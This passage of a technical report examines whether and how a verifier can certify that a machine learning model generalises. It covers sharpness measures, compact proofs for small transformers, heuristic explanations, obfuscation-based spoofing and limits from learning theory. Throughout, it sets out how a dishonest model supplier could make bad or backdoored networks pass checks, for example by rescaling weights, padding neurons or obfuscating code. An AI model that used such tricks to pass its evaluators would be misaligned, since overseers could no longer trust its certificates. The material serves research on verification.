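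A correlation is also an average over a collection of networks, and all these tests used networks from ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues left out networks trained on random labels because they considered them artificial and likely to lead to misleading conclusions. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain why ordinary networks generalise, but the excluded networks are the ones that matter most to Arthur. Soundness must hold for every model, not just on average. If a measure wrongly approved one bad network in a million, Merlin could find about ten of them by trying ten million bad networks, and he could find them much faster by training a network to score well.

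If the score is sharpness, Merlin doesn't even need to search. Since a ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose a tiny network computes $w_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with $w_1=w_2=1$. Merlin can change the weights to $w_1=1000$ and $w_2=0.001$, and the network still gives the same answer to every input. Adding 0.01 to $w_2$ raises the original network's output by 1 per cent, but it multiplies the new network's output by eleven. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this symmetry to show that a deep ReLU network has equivalent versions that are arbitrarily sharper, all with the same true error.

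Merlin would rather make a bad network look flat, and a similar trick achieves this. Let $f_w$ be a ReLU network with $d$ layers and, for simplicity, no constant terms. If he multiplies all the weights by a large number $c$, then

$$f_{cw+\epsilon}(x)=c^d\,f_{w+\epsilon/c}(x)$$

The factor $c^d$ multiplies the scores of all the classes equally, so the answers don't change. But Arthur's disturbance $\epsilon$ now has the same effect as one $c$ times smaller. If the original network gets every training example right, a large enough $c$ keeps them all right after any disturbance of length $\rho$. The margins also grow with $c$, which pushes both the usual training loss and the sharpness towards zero. This works equally well for a network that has memorised random labels and one that generalises.

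### Networks that fit and fail

Networks trained on genuine labels from different random starting points tend to generalise about equally well. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) examined whether the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, alone explains this, using a starting point built from the training images without their true labels. Broadly, the network is first trained on those images with random labels until it has memorised them, and then trained on the true labels in the ordinary way. It ends up fitting the true labels but generalising badly, so bad networks can't be ignored just because the labels are genuine.

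Merlin could therefore hand Arthur a badly overfitted network whose last stage of training was completely standard. Even if a measure correlates highly with generalisation among networks with ordinary starting points, Arthur can't infer from that how it will score this one.

Scale-invariant measures avoid some of these problems. Arthur can limit the change to each weight to a fixed percentage of that weight:

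$$|\epsilon_i|\le\rho\,|w_i|\quad\text{for every weight } i$$

In the tiny network, a change of 1 per cent to $w_2$ then has the same effect before and after rescaling. If Arthur also measures the training error instead of the loss after the disturbance, Merlin gains nothing by multiplying all the weights by $c$. The sharpness measure that did best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues was of this type. They recorded how large a disturbance, relative to its weights, a network could withstand before its training error reached 10 per cent.

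WeightWatcher's $\alpha$ also stays the same if Merlin multiplies a whole layer by a constant, since this scales every eigenvalue by the same factor. But he can add neurons whose incoming weights are very large and whose outgoing weights are zero. These neurons don't affect the model's answers, but their incoming weights largely determine the layer's largest eigenvalues, so he can give the tail of the spectrum almost any shape. Arthur could delete every neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, but Merlin could then make those weights tiny instead.

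Invariance doesn't make a measure sound either. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found cases in two-layer ReLU networks where some of the flattest models that fit the data do not generalise. No fitting model is flatter than these, so if Arthur sets a limit on sharpness that accepts any fitting model, he accepts these too. In some of these cases, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found models that generalise, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

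### Narrower claims

People who propose these measures rarely present them as certificates. A measure that ranks three pairs in four correctly can help a developer who has trained 50 networks honestly, has little data to spare and wants to know which network to keep. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a useful theory must have a limited scope, and that researchers should find out where each measure works. Among networks trained only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they found that some measures were quite reliable in 90 per cent of the comparisons.

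*Position* (2025) argues that many of these measures are fragile, because small changes to the training procedure can alter the score a lot while the network performs almost the same. Arthur doesn't know how Merlin trained the model, so he cannot correct for this.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, try to extend the claim to irregularly trained networks. They note that researchers had validated earlier sharpness measures only on honestly trained models and clean data. A network may be flat on average but sharp for some examples, or sit in a small flat area surrounded by sharp ones. Their measure therefore disturbs the weights in successive steps, each using a small random batch of training examples, and records the sharpness after every step. A network in a wide flat region should stay flat throughout.

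Tan and colleagues report that this measure correlates more strongly with generalisation than earlier ones. It also flagged overfitted networks and networks with backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed. This is better evidence for Arthur's purposes than a test on ordinary networks, because some of the models were deliberately bad. But their theorem bounds how sharp the network becomes during the disturbances, starting from a stable region, and does not bound its true error. The link to true error is still a correlation, though over a wider collection of networks. They also provide cryptographic proofs that a developer computed the score correctly, but these do not strengthen that link.

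A sound weight-based score would need a theorem that a low score implies a low true error, but Gastpar and colleagues' result means no such bound can be tight for every distribution. Wen and colleagues found cases in which flatness provably implies generalisation, but whether it does depends on the architecture and the data distribution.

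## How hard it is to judge an arbitrary model

The scores in the previous section were meant to judge whether any network Arthur receives generalises. For the NP claim, Arthur only needs to verify a model that Merlin has put into a form chosen for checking. Completeness requires only that at least one model passes, so Arthur may reject good models that he can't understand.

Judging an arbitrary model can be harder than obtaining one that Arthur can check, even if he knows everything about the problem. Suppose the inputs are strings of 300 bits and the right answer is always "no". Merlin takes a logical formula with 300 variables and delivers a model that answers "yes" exactly when the input makes the formula true. This model is perfect if and only if no setting of the variables satisfies the formula, so a fast procedure for recognising perfect models would also solve satisfiability. But Arthur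 can insist on a model that consists of the single instruction to answer "no", which he can check at a glance.

Perfection is a strict standard. If only one setting in $2^{300}$ satisfies the formula, the model is imperfect, but nobody will ever see it make a mistake. If Arthur can generate random inputs and work out the right answers, he can run the 90-example hold-out test on the model he has received. Judging the model is hard when he wants to rule out rare mistakes or can't get fresh examples.

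### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task is completely specified, because there are $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, all equally likely, and anyone can work out the right answer to each. A network's accuracy on this task is therefore a mathematical fact about its weights, which one can prove without any training data.

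The 151 trained networks had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) operations. Each additional number in the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks compute their answers. Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average over the four numbers. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. In the sequence (10, 37, 52, 20), the 52 gets over 100 million times the weight of the 37. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number determines the output.

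Because the head takes an average, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences is provably right on a mixed one too. For (10, 37, 52, 20), the simpler sequences keep 52 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and use at most one of the other two numbers, as in (10, 10, 52, 20) and (37, 37, 52, 20). The number of cases then scales with 64³ for any sequence length, instead of with 64⁴ or a higher power.

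| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences ("cubic") | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the network separately ("sub-cubic") | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. A sub-cubic proof cannot cover every combination of three numbers, so it bounds different parts of the network separately and adds the worst cases together. This can make the bound lower than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 0 or 10 depending on some number $y$, and another contributes 10 or 0 depending on the same $y$. The total is always 10, but the two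 minima add up to 0 because they occur at different values of $y$. If the second part depends mainly on $y$, one can move its average for each $y$ into the first part and bound only the remainder separately. This recovers the full 10 in the example, and for the networks it raises the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

Small approximation errors are harder to handle. The pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the network's attention, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the attention is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix and assumed that the errors would combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial. They expect this to happen in larger networks too, because there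 may be no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. Their networks had only one layer and lacked some standard components of a transformer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that reads a network's weights together with an explanation of how the network works, and returns a worst-case bound on its performance. The explanation is part of the certificate, but Arthur does not have to trust it, because the theorem behind each proof strategy holds for any weights, and a wrong explanation can only produce a poor bound. He also doesn't have to allow for unlucky samples. He does need a formal definition of the right answer, which he has for a task like finding the largest of four numbers but not for predicting next quarter's stock returns.

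### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that seeks mathematical ways to predict AI models' behaviour, funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with why it works. Showing that errors don't build up requires proving that a certain kind of structure is absent, which is hard even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it to be true.

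ARC proposes to assume by default that there is no such structure, and to revise the estimate if someone points some out. For the digits of π, this gives one tenth. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Its heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest of several numbers follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The result was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' results were.

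A heuristic explanation is not a proof, so ARC judges its quality by counting bits of surprise. In one example, a logic circuit with eight inputs always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given either answer, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an "or", which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and leaves $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106$ bits of surprise, for a total of 107. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other half. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "A or not A" is always true. The total plays a similar role to the one in the length bound, where a longer description must reduce errors enough to offset its added length.

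Even tiny networks are hard to explain to this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, many trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC used a handful of operations on the weights to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for a 10-parameter network that reads two numbers. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as accurate. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers.

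ARC cannot yet estimate the accuracy of a 432-parameter network from its weights as efficiently as by sampling, and would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. The network takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The analysis identified roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, but most of the others have too many strong connections to separate out.

There has been more progress with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for plain networks with random weights $\theta$ and random Gaussian inputs $X$. It estimates the average output,

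$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}[M_\theta(X)]$$

without running the network once. Instead, it passes an approximate description of the whole distribution of signals from layer to layer. If a network has $n$ neurons in each layer, sampling takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, and the new method takes $n/\varepsilon^2$. The paper itself, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons the method beat sampling over seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. (This counts arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the unoptimised program was often slower.)

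The method did even better on rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs reveals almost nothing about an output that occurs much less often than once in $N$ inputs. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 per cent. But it relies on the weights being random, which makes the signals in each layer close to Gaussian. Training creates specific departures from this, and the method would have to identify which of them matter. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

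For trained networks, the plan is to give the estimator a written explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let a suitable algorithm match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. The explanation need not make sense to a human. An explanation could satisfy an early version of the conjecture by simply stating the answer, so the current version requires the algorithm to answer a question drawn at random from a large family.

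This resembles a certificate, but the conjecture is only that a helpful explanation exists, not that Arthur would notice a misleading one, so it gives something like completeness without soundness. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training rather than take it from Merlin, using about as much compute as the training itself.

### Ruling out the alternatives with examples

One can also try to certify a model purely by its answers. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) use "certificate" to mean a set of labelled examples rather than a string that accompanies a model. Given a class of models $H$ and a target function $f$ in it, a set of examples is a certificate for $f$ if every model in $H$ that gets all of them right agrees with $f$ on every input. The question is how small such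 a set can be.

The answer depends heavily on the class. A threshold gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches some value. In the class of circuits with at most $s$ threshold gates, where $s$ is a fixed power of the input length $n$, some functions have certificates whose size is also bounded by a power of $n$. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved that if the class allows one more gate, a certificate for any function in the original class must include all $2^n$ possible inputs. This holds for circuits with at least two layers of gates.

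To see why, take a circuit for $f$ with four inputs and add a gate that detects the input 1011. The gate gives the first, third and fourth bits a weight of 1 and the second a weight of $-1$, and it outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3, which happens only for 1011. Then connect this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to outweigh all the other inputs to the output gate. The new circuit is wrong on 1011 and right on every other input, so only the example 1011 can rule it out. There is one such circuit for each of the $2^n$ inputs, and each takes a different example to rule out, so a certificate needs all $2^n$ examples, which is over a billion for 30 inputs.

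A similar result holds for a type of transformer, where one extra attention head and six extra internal coordinates are enough. The result also survives if one tolerates some mistakes, as long as their number grows only like a power of $n$. But if one tolerates a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of mistakes, the number of examples needed is only of the order of

$$\frac{\ln|H|}{\varepsilon}$$

where $|H|$ is the number of functions in the class. This is the same ratio of description length to tolerated error as in the length bound. The exponential cost comes from demanding near-perfection.

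To see whether ordinary training produces such near-misses, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct additions of two binary numbers. They trained 150 networks for each of three lengths, 8, 10 and 12 bits, and kept only those that made no mistakes on two large checks. On held-out numbers, 1 of the remaining 8-bit networks still made mistakes, as did 10 of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks failed on the same example, so exposing them all takes at least ten examples. With examples drawn at random, a 95 per cent chance of catching all ten would require 3,010,601 examples, about 96 per cent of the test set.

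Those ten networks made a median of five mistakes on some 3.1 million test examples. If Arthur tolerates a true error of 5 per cent, he would be right to accept all of them. He can also look inside the circuit, an advantage that this definition of a certificate leaves out. A gate that detects one specific input outputs 0 on every training example, unless that input is among them. Counterfactual Simulation would miss this gate because it flips only values that occur, but Arthur could substitute a constant for every gate whose output never changes across the training examples. Merlin could respond by rewriting the circuit so that Arthur can't find the gate.

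### A perfect model and a useless one that look alike

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, asked how far Merlin could take this. In one of their examples, a pharmaceutical company publishes a study comparing two drugs, along with a complex model that fits the data perfectly. Doctors use the model to choose treatments, but the company has deliberately made it give the wrong answer for certain patients in order to sell them a third drug. An independent study would reveal this but be too expensive.

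In their formal setting, everyone knows the input distribution in the sense that anyone can quickly check whether an input is valid, but only the task's designer can quickly produce new valid inputs. Medical records are a rough analogy, since it's easier to recognise a plausible record than to obtain the records of next year's patients.

The theorem assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. The first, indistinguishability obfuscation, is a fast way to scramble programs. If two programs have the same length and running time and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have broken some of the proposed methods, but Moitra and colleagues cite a more recent one that works if four further assumptions hold. The second tool is a unique signature scheme, in which every message has exactly one valid signature that anyone can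 check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Under these assumptions, there is a task and an efficient learning algorithm for it that always outputs a program that gets every training example right. The number of training examples can grow as any fixed power of the input length. With probability one half, the program is right on all valid inputs. Otherwise it is right on exactly half of them, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no question. No efficient algorithm that reads the training data and the program's code can distinguish these two cases with accuracy above two thirds. In outline, this is because every valid input carries signatures that Arthur cannot forge, and the scrambling hides what the program does with signatures absent from the training data.

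The theorem by Gastpar and colleagues, on estimating the true error of overparameterised models, concerned a lack of information, but here Arthur lacks only computing power. With unlimited time, he could list all the valid inputs and run the program on each. Moitra and colleagues also ask whether some quickly computable function of a network's parameters, such as the product of spectral norms, always controls its true error. If the assumptions hold, the result implies that no such function exists for arbitrary networks.

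They also proved a weaker version without any unproven assumption. For any limit on Arthur's running time of the form $n^{c}$, where $n$ is the input length, there is a task and a polynomial-time learning algorithm, possibly much slower than Arthur, whose output he cannot judge for infinitely many $n$. In this version the program is right on either nearly all inputs or about half, and Arthur again cannot tell which with accuracy above two thirds. An Arthur with more time might succeed, whereas the stronger version rules out every polynomial-time check at once.

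Moitra and colleagues remark that an unconditional result has to be weaker in some such way. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If P were equal to PSPACE, Arthur could efficiently find a good approximation to the target function, go through all the valid inputs, and measure how often the program was right. An unconditional proof of the stronger version would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

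One ARC researcher, writing in his own name, says that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each structure as it forms, which would make its check extrinsic.

### Refusing what one cannot read

The theorem shows that Arthur cannot judge every program he might receive, but he can reject a program for being unreadable. The argument that follows is an inference from Moitra and colleagues' definitions, and they do not make it themselves.

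Let $p$ be the probability that Arthur's check accepts the scrambled program when it is perfect, and $q$ the probability that it accepts when the program is useless. Arthur could use the check to guess which he has, by guessing "perfect" whenever it accepts. Since both cases are equally likely, he would be right with probability

$$\frac{p+(1-q)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

By the theorem this cannot exceed two thirds, so $p$ is at most $q+\frac13$. If the check is sound with a failure probability of 1 per cent, $q$ is at most 0.01 and $p$ is at most about 0.34. Such a check must therefore reject the perfect scrambled program at least about two thirds of the time. If Merlin has an excellent model and no other way to write it, the check will usually reject it.

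In the setting of the theorem, however, Merlin has another way to write it. The target function in the main construction is 1 for every valid input, and Moitra and colleagues call it trivial to learn. The program "return 1" is perfect, and its description takes 56 bits at seven bits per character. By the counting argument for short models, 883 training examples are enough to certify that a program of that length has a true error of at most 5 per cent, with a failure probability of 1 per cent.

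So the length check is sound here, as it is for every distribution, and it is also complete. Arthur can't tell the two scrambled programs apart, but he doesn't need to, because the check rejects both. The useless one is too long because it has to contain information about every training example to get them all right. The construction pads the perfect one to the same length so that the two can't be distinguished by length.

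The theorem therefore rules out an efficient procedure that decides for every model whether it generalises, but leaves open whether an efficient verifier exists. A task whose answer is always 1 cannot refute the NP claim, because a refutation for some range of tasks must show that good models exist for those tasks but that no sound and efficient check accepts enough of these models to be complete.

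If Arthur refuses unreadable models, how much he loses depends on how many good models have a readable form. A network can be unreadable even if Merlin hasn't deliberately scrambled it. ARC trained its 432-parameter network in the ordinary way and knew exactly what task it performed, but still could not derive the network's accuracy efficiently from the weights.

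## What must be assumed about the data

Whether a good model has a form that Arthur can check depends on the data. The length check is sound for every distribution, provided that the examples are independent draws from it, so Arthur can trust a model that passes without assuming anything else about the world. But he needs a further assumption to expect that any model will pass. If no rule of at most 4,320 bits fits the 60,000 MNIST labels, he will reject everything Merlin sends, including any good models. No check is complete for every possible set of labels.

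### No free lunch

Suppose there are 120,000 possible images, all equally likely, each with a fixed yes-or-no label. Arthur has a sample of 60,000, but since draws can repeat, it covers only about 39 per cent of the possible images. Suppose also that someone chose each label by tossing a coin. Any learning algorithm will then be wrong, on average, on half of the other 61 per cent, so its average true error is at least 30 per cent. This is an average over all possible labellings, so for at least one of them the algorithm's error is that high, even though a perfect model for that labelling exists.

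This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg (2023) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that every algorithm has situations in which it does badly and a different algorithm would do well.

The same calculation rules out a check that works for every labelling. Suppose a check were sound and complete for every labelling, with a tolerated error of 5 per cent and a failure probability of 1 per cent. A learner could then search for a model that the check accepts, and its average error would be at most about 6 per cent. But we have just seen that every learner's error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 30 per cent. More computing power wouldn't help, because the argument already allows the learner to try every possible model.

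A guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited data is easier to obtain but not very useful. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) discusses a learner that memorises its training examples and answers 0 to everything else. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, this learner's error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, because it eventually memorises nearly every input that is likely to come up, but there is no limit on how many examples this may take.

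### How much any check can certify

Arthur must therefore settle for a check that works for only some labelling rules, or targets. The limit derived below is this report's own inference. It starts from the observation, which Gastpar and colleagues also use, that choosing the model with the best guarantee is itself a way of learning.

Suppose a check is sound for every distribution, and let $F$ be a set of targets for which it is also complete under every distribution of inputs. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of $F$, and choose $d$ inputs that the targets in $F$ can label yes or no in every combination. Give one input probability $1-4\varepsilon$, divide the remaining $4\varepsilon$ equally among the other $d-1$, and label each of those by a coin toss. Since $F$ contains a target for every combination of labels, the check must work however the coins land.

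In a sample of $m$ examples, about $4\varepsilon m$ are rare inputs, so a learner sees at most that many different ones on average. On those it hasn't seen, it is wrong half the time. Its average error from the rare inputs is therefore at least

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{2}\left(1-\frac{4\varepsilon m}{d-1}\right)$$

A learner that searches for an accepted model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. Even then, the rare inputs cannot add more than $4\varepsilon$ to its error. This gives

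$$2\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{4\varepsilon m}{d-1}\right)\le\varepsilon+4\varepsilon\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\le1+\frac{8\varepsilon m}{1-4\delta}$$

The targets that $m$ examples can certify thus have VC dimension at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon m$. For a yes-or-no question about MNIST, such as whether the digit is a 7, $\varepsilon m$ is 3,000 and the VC dimension is at most 25,001.

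The length check comes fairly close to this. Suppose Arthur's code uses 4,320 bits to list the labels of 4,320 particular inputs and answers "no" to all others. The check then certifies a set of targets with a VC dimension of 4,320. Any other check that must work for every distribution of inputs could raise that figure less than sixfold, whether it examined circuits, weights or anything else in the model.

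The cap applies to the targets, not to the size of the models. A check based on sample compression, for example, can accept a network with billions of weights. But such networks can compute far more functions than any check can certify. A family that can fit every labelling of 60,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 60,000. If the tolerated error is below about 12 per cent, the cap is lower than the number of training examples, so no check can certify every function an overparameterised family can compute.

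Only the labels were random in this derivation, so the cap would still hold for the distribution we used even if Arthur knew exactly how common each input is. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, note that the standard lower bound for PAC learning also holds when the learner knows the input distribution.

Other distributions can be much easier. In an example from Dughmi and Pour, all but $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ inputs have the same label, so a million inputs include at most 1,000 exceptions. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner can give every input the label of a single labelled example and have an average error of about 0.2 per cent. The same learner does badly if the exceptions come up much more often than the other inputs. Arthur can test for this with unlabelled inputs, but he needs on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them, or roughly 1,000 here. With far fewer, he can't distinguish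 the easy distribution from a bad one, so he can't certify the low error even when the learner achieves it.

### Estimating the error instead

Arthur could ask for an estimate of the true error instead of a verdict. The theorem by Gastpar and colleagues shows that, for very flexible families, such estimates are accurate to within about 12.5 percentage points at best. This figure comes from comparing two ways Merlin could have arrived at the same model.

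Take a set of equally likely images that the family can label in every possible way, and a sample half as large as the set. In one case, Merlin delivers the same model $h$ whatever the data, and the labels happen to match $h$ exactly, so its true error is zero. In the other case, he picks at random from the models that fit the sample and happens to pick $h$. At least half of the images are not in the sample, and $h$ is wrong on about half of those, so its true error is at least about 25 per cent. Arthur sees the same sample and the same model in both cases, so his estimate must be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them. Unlike in the earlier argument with two distributions, the labels here are not tailored to the sample.

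Gastpar and colleagues stress that the setting is ordinary. The images could be those in MNIST, with half used for training. The estimate fails because there is no assumption about how the images relate to their labels.

An upper bound on the error has the same problem. Consider an algorithm that picks, from all the models that fit the sample, the one with the lowest bound. If the bound were always valid, and also low for the perfect model under every labelling, this algorithm would learn every labelling. Gastpar and colleagues define the overparameterised setting as one where no algorithm can do this. So in this setting, a bound that is valid for every distribution and algorithm must sometimes be high for a perfect model.

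Knowing the learning algorithm can help. If Arthur knows that Merlin delivers the same model whatever the data, the whole training set works like a hold-out set, and the training error is an excellent estimate of the model's true error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns one part of a sufficiently rich family well, nobody can reliably estimate its error across the whole family, even with a complete description of the algorithm.

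One of their examples uses remainders. Each input is a list of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them is divided by 11. Two different sets of weights give the same label for only one input in eleven, so a model with the wrong weights has an error of 91 per cent. Suppose an algorithm gets $n$ examples, with $n$ smaller than $d$, and returns a rule that uses only the first $n$ numbers in the list whenever such a rule fits the examples. If the true rule uses only those numbers, the algorithm usually finds it. If the true rule also uses other numbers, a rule that uses only the first $n$ will usually still fit all the examples, because choosing its weights means solving $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. The algorithm then returns that rule, which has an error of 91 per cent.

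Arthur sees a perfect fit either way. No estimation method can, for every such rule, come within about 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60 per cent of the time. Guessing either 0 or 91 per cent by coin toss would be right half the time.

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions it is meant for, or which properties the learning algorithm must have. They acknowledge that researchers may disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover and whether a bound needs to be tight in every case. Any assumption about the algorithm makes Arthur's check extrinsic, and he has only Merlin's word that the assumption is true.

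### When new cases differ from old ones

All of these guarantees apply only to new examples from the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose a diagnostic model has a true error of 5 per cent, and all its mistakes are on patients with one disease, which 5 per cent of patients have. If an outbreak raises that share to half, the error rises to 50 per cent, and a certificate that was correct for the earlier population no longer applies.

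Arthur can allow for such a change only if he knows how large it can be. Let $D'$ be the new distribution, and suppose no set of labelled cases has a probability under $D'$ that differs by more than $\tau$ from its probability under $D$. Then

$$L_{D'}(h)\le L_D(h)+\tau$$

If the certified error is 5 per cent and $\tau$ is 3 percentage points, the new error is at most 8 per cent. But the training data contain no information about $\tau$. Unlabelled new inputs may reveal that patients have changed, but not that a new treatment has altered outcomes for patients whose records look the same as before.

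A hold-out set from the old data has the same weakness. The proofs for small transformers also have it, since they establish accuracy only when all sequences are equally likely.

The examples may also not be independent. If the 60,000 examples were 6,000 different ones, each appearing ten times, the length limit would fall from 4,320 bits to 425. The problem is less obvious in Arthur's company accounts. The returns of 1,000 companies in the same quarter all depend on the state of the market, so they are worth far fewer than 1,000 independent examples.

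Using a model can even change the distribution. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whose objection Sterkenburg discusses, points out that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can alter the distribution they learned from. If enough investors trade on Merlin's model, they will change the returns it is supposed to predict.

Even with a stable distribution and a failure probability of 1 per cent, far more than 1 per cent of accepted models can be bad. Suppose Arthur works on 1,000 problems, and only ten have a rule that a model could learn. He accepts a good model for each of those ten. On the other 990 he may accept a bad model 1 per cent of the time, which gives about ten more. About half of his certificates are then wrong, although the check is sound. This is a worst case, because the length check would almost never accept a model of pure noise. Sterkenburg warns that these guarantees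 apply before anyone draws the sample, and that a conclusion about a particular model needs a further step. One such step, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the model is good or something very unusual has happened.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting an observation than for fitting one that its author already had. They call the second case accommodation. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober suggested that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting.

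On this view, a successful prediction is indirect evidence about how the theorist worked. Suppose half of all theorists balance fit against simplicity and the other half overfit. Both groups fit the known data, so a good fit doesn't distinguish them. But suppose the careful theorists' models pass a new test 80 per cent of the time and the others' only 5 per cent of the time. A model that passes then comes from a careful theorist with a probability of

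$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.05}\approx94\%$$

The argument depends on claims about how likely careful and careless theorists are to succeed, and at least one philosopher has replied that there is no good reason to accept one of those claims.

This reason for preferring prediction disappears if we already know that a theorist took care not to overfit. Merlin hides his method, so Arthur would learn a lot from a successful prediction, but he would have to wait months for it. A length limit also guards against overfitting, and Arthur can check it immediately on the finished model.

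*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) notes that early writers on the subject commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time. In machine learning it makes more sense to distinguish them by whether anyone used the observation to build the model, so a ten-year-old hold-out example can still be a fair test.

### Grue and the choice of code

A length limit depends on a code, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's mid-twentieth-century puzzle about the word "grue" challenges the idea that any code is neutral. For a chosen future date, an object is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that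 date.

Whether "grue" is a more complicated word than "green" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Suppose another language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where "bleen" has the same definition as "grue" with green and blue exchanged. Its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

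The length check is still sound. All of Arthur's emeralds come from before the date. If the guarantee covers only emeralds from that distribution, both hypotheses have a true error of zero, and he can rightly certify both. He cannot conclude from this which one holds after the date, because those emeralds come from a different distribution.

But the choice of code does affect completeness. Any rule has a one-bit description in some code and a description too long to certify in another. The guarantee holds for any code fixed in advance, but a good model will pass only if the code suits the problem. Sterkenburg concludes that description length is not an objective measure of how simple an individual model is.

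A common reply, that the choice of language hardly matters, is true only with enough data. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another with an interpreter, which adds only a fixed number of bits. But an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, and the whole allowance for MNIST is 4,320.

### A defence of Occam's razor

Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a version of Occam's razor, based on the simplicity of a whole family of models instead of a single model. He measures this simplicity by VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how the individual models are described, so replacing "green" with "grue" doesn't change it. The measure can conflict with ordinary ideas of simplicity. For example, the curves $\sin\alpha x$ have only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for every size there is a set of inputs that they can label in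 every possible way. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni therefore prefer to say that learning theory trades fit against "something else". Sterkenburg replies that a family that can fit almost anything is complex in a natural sense.

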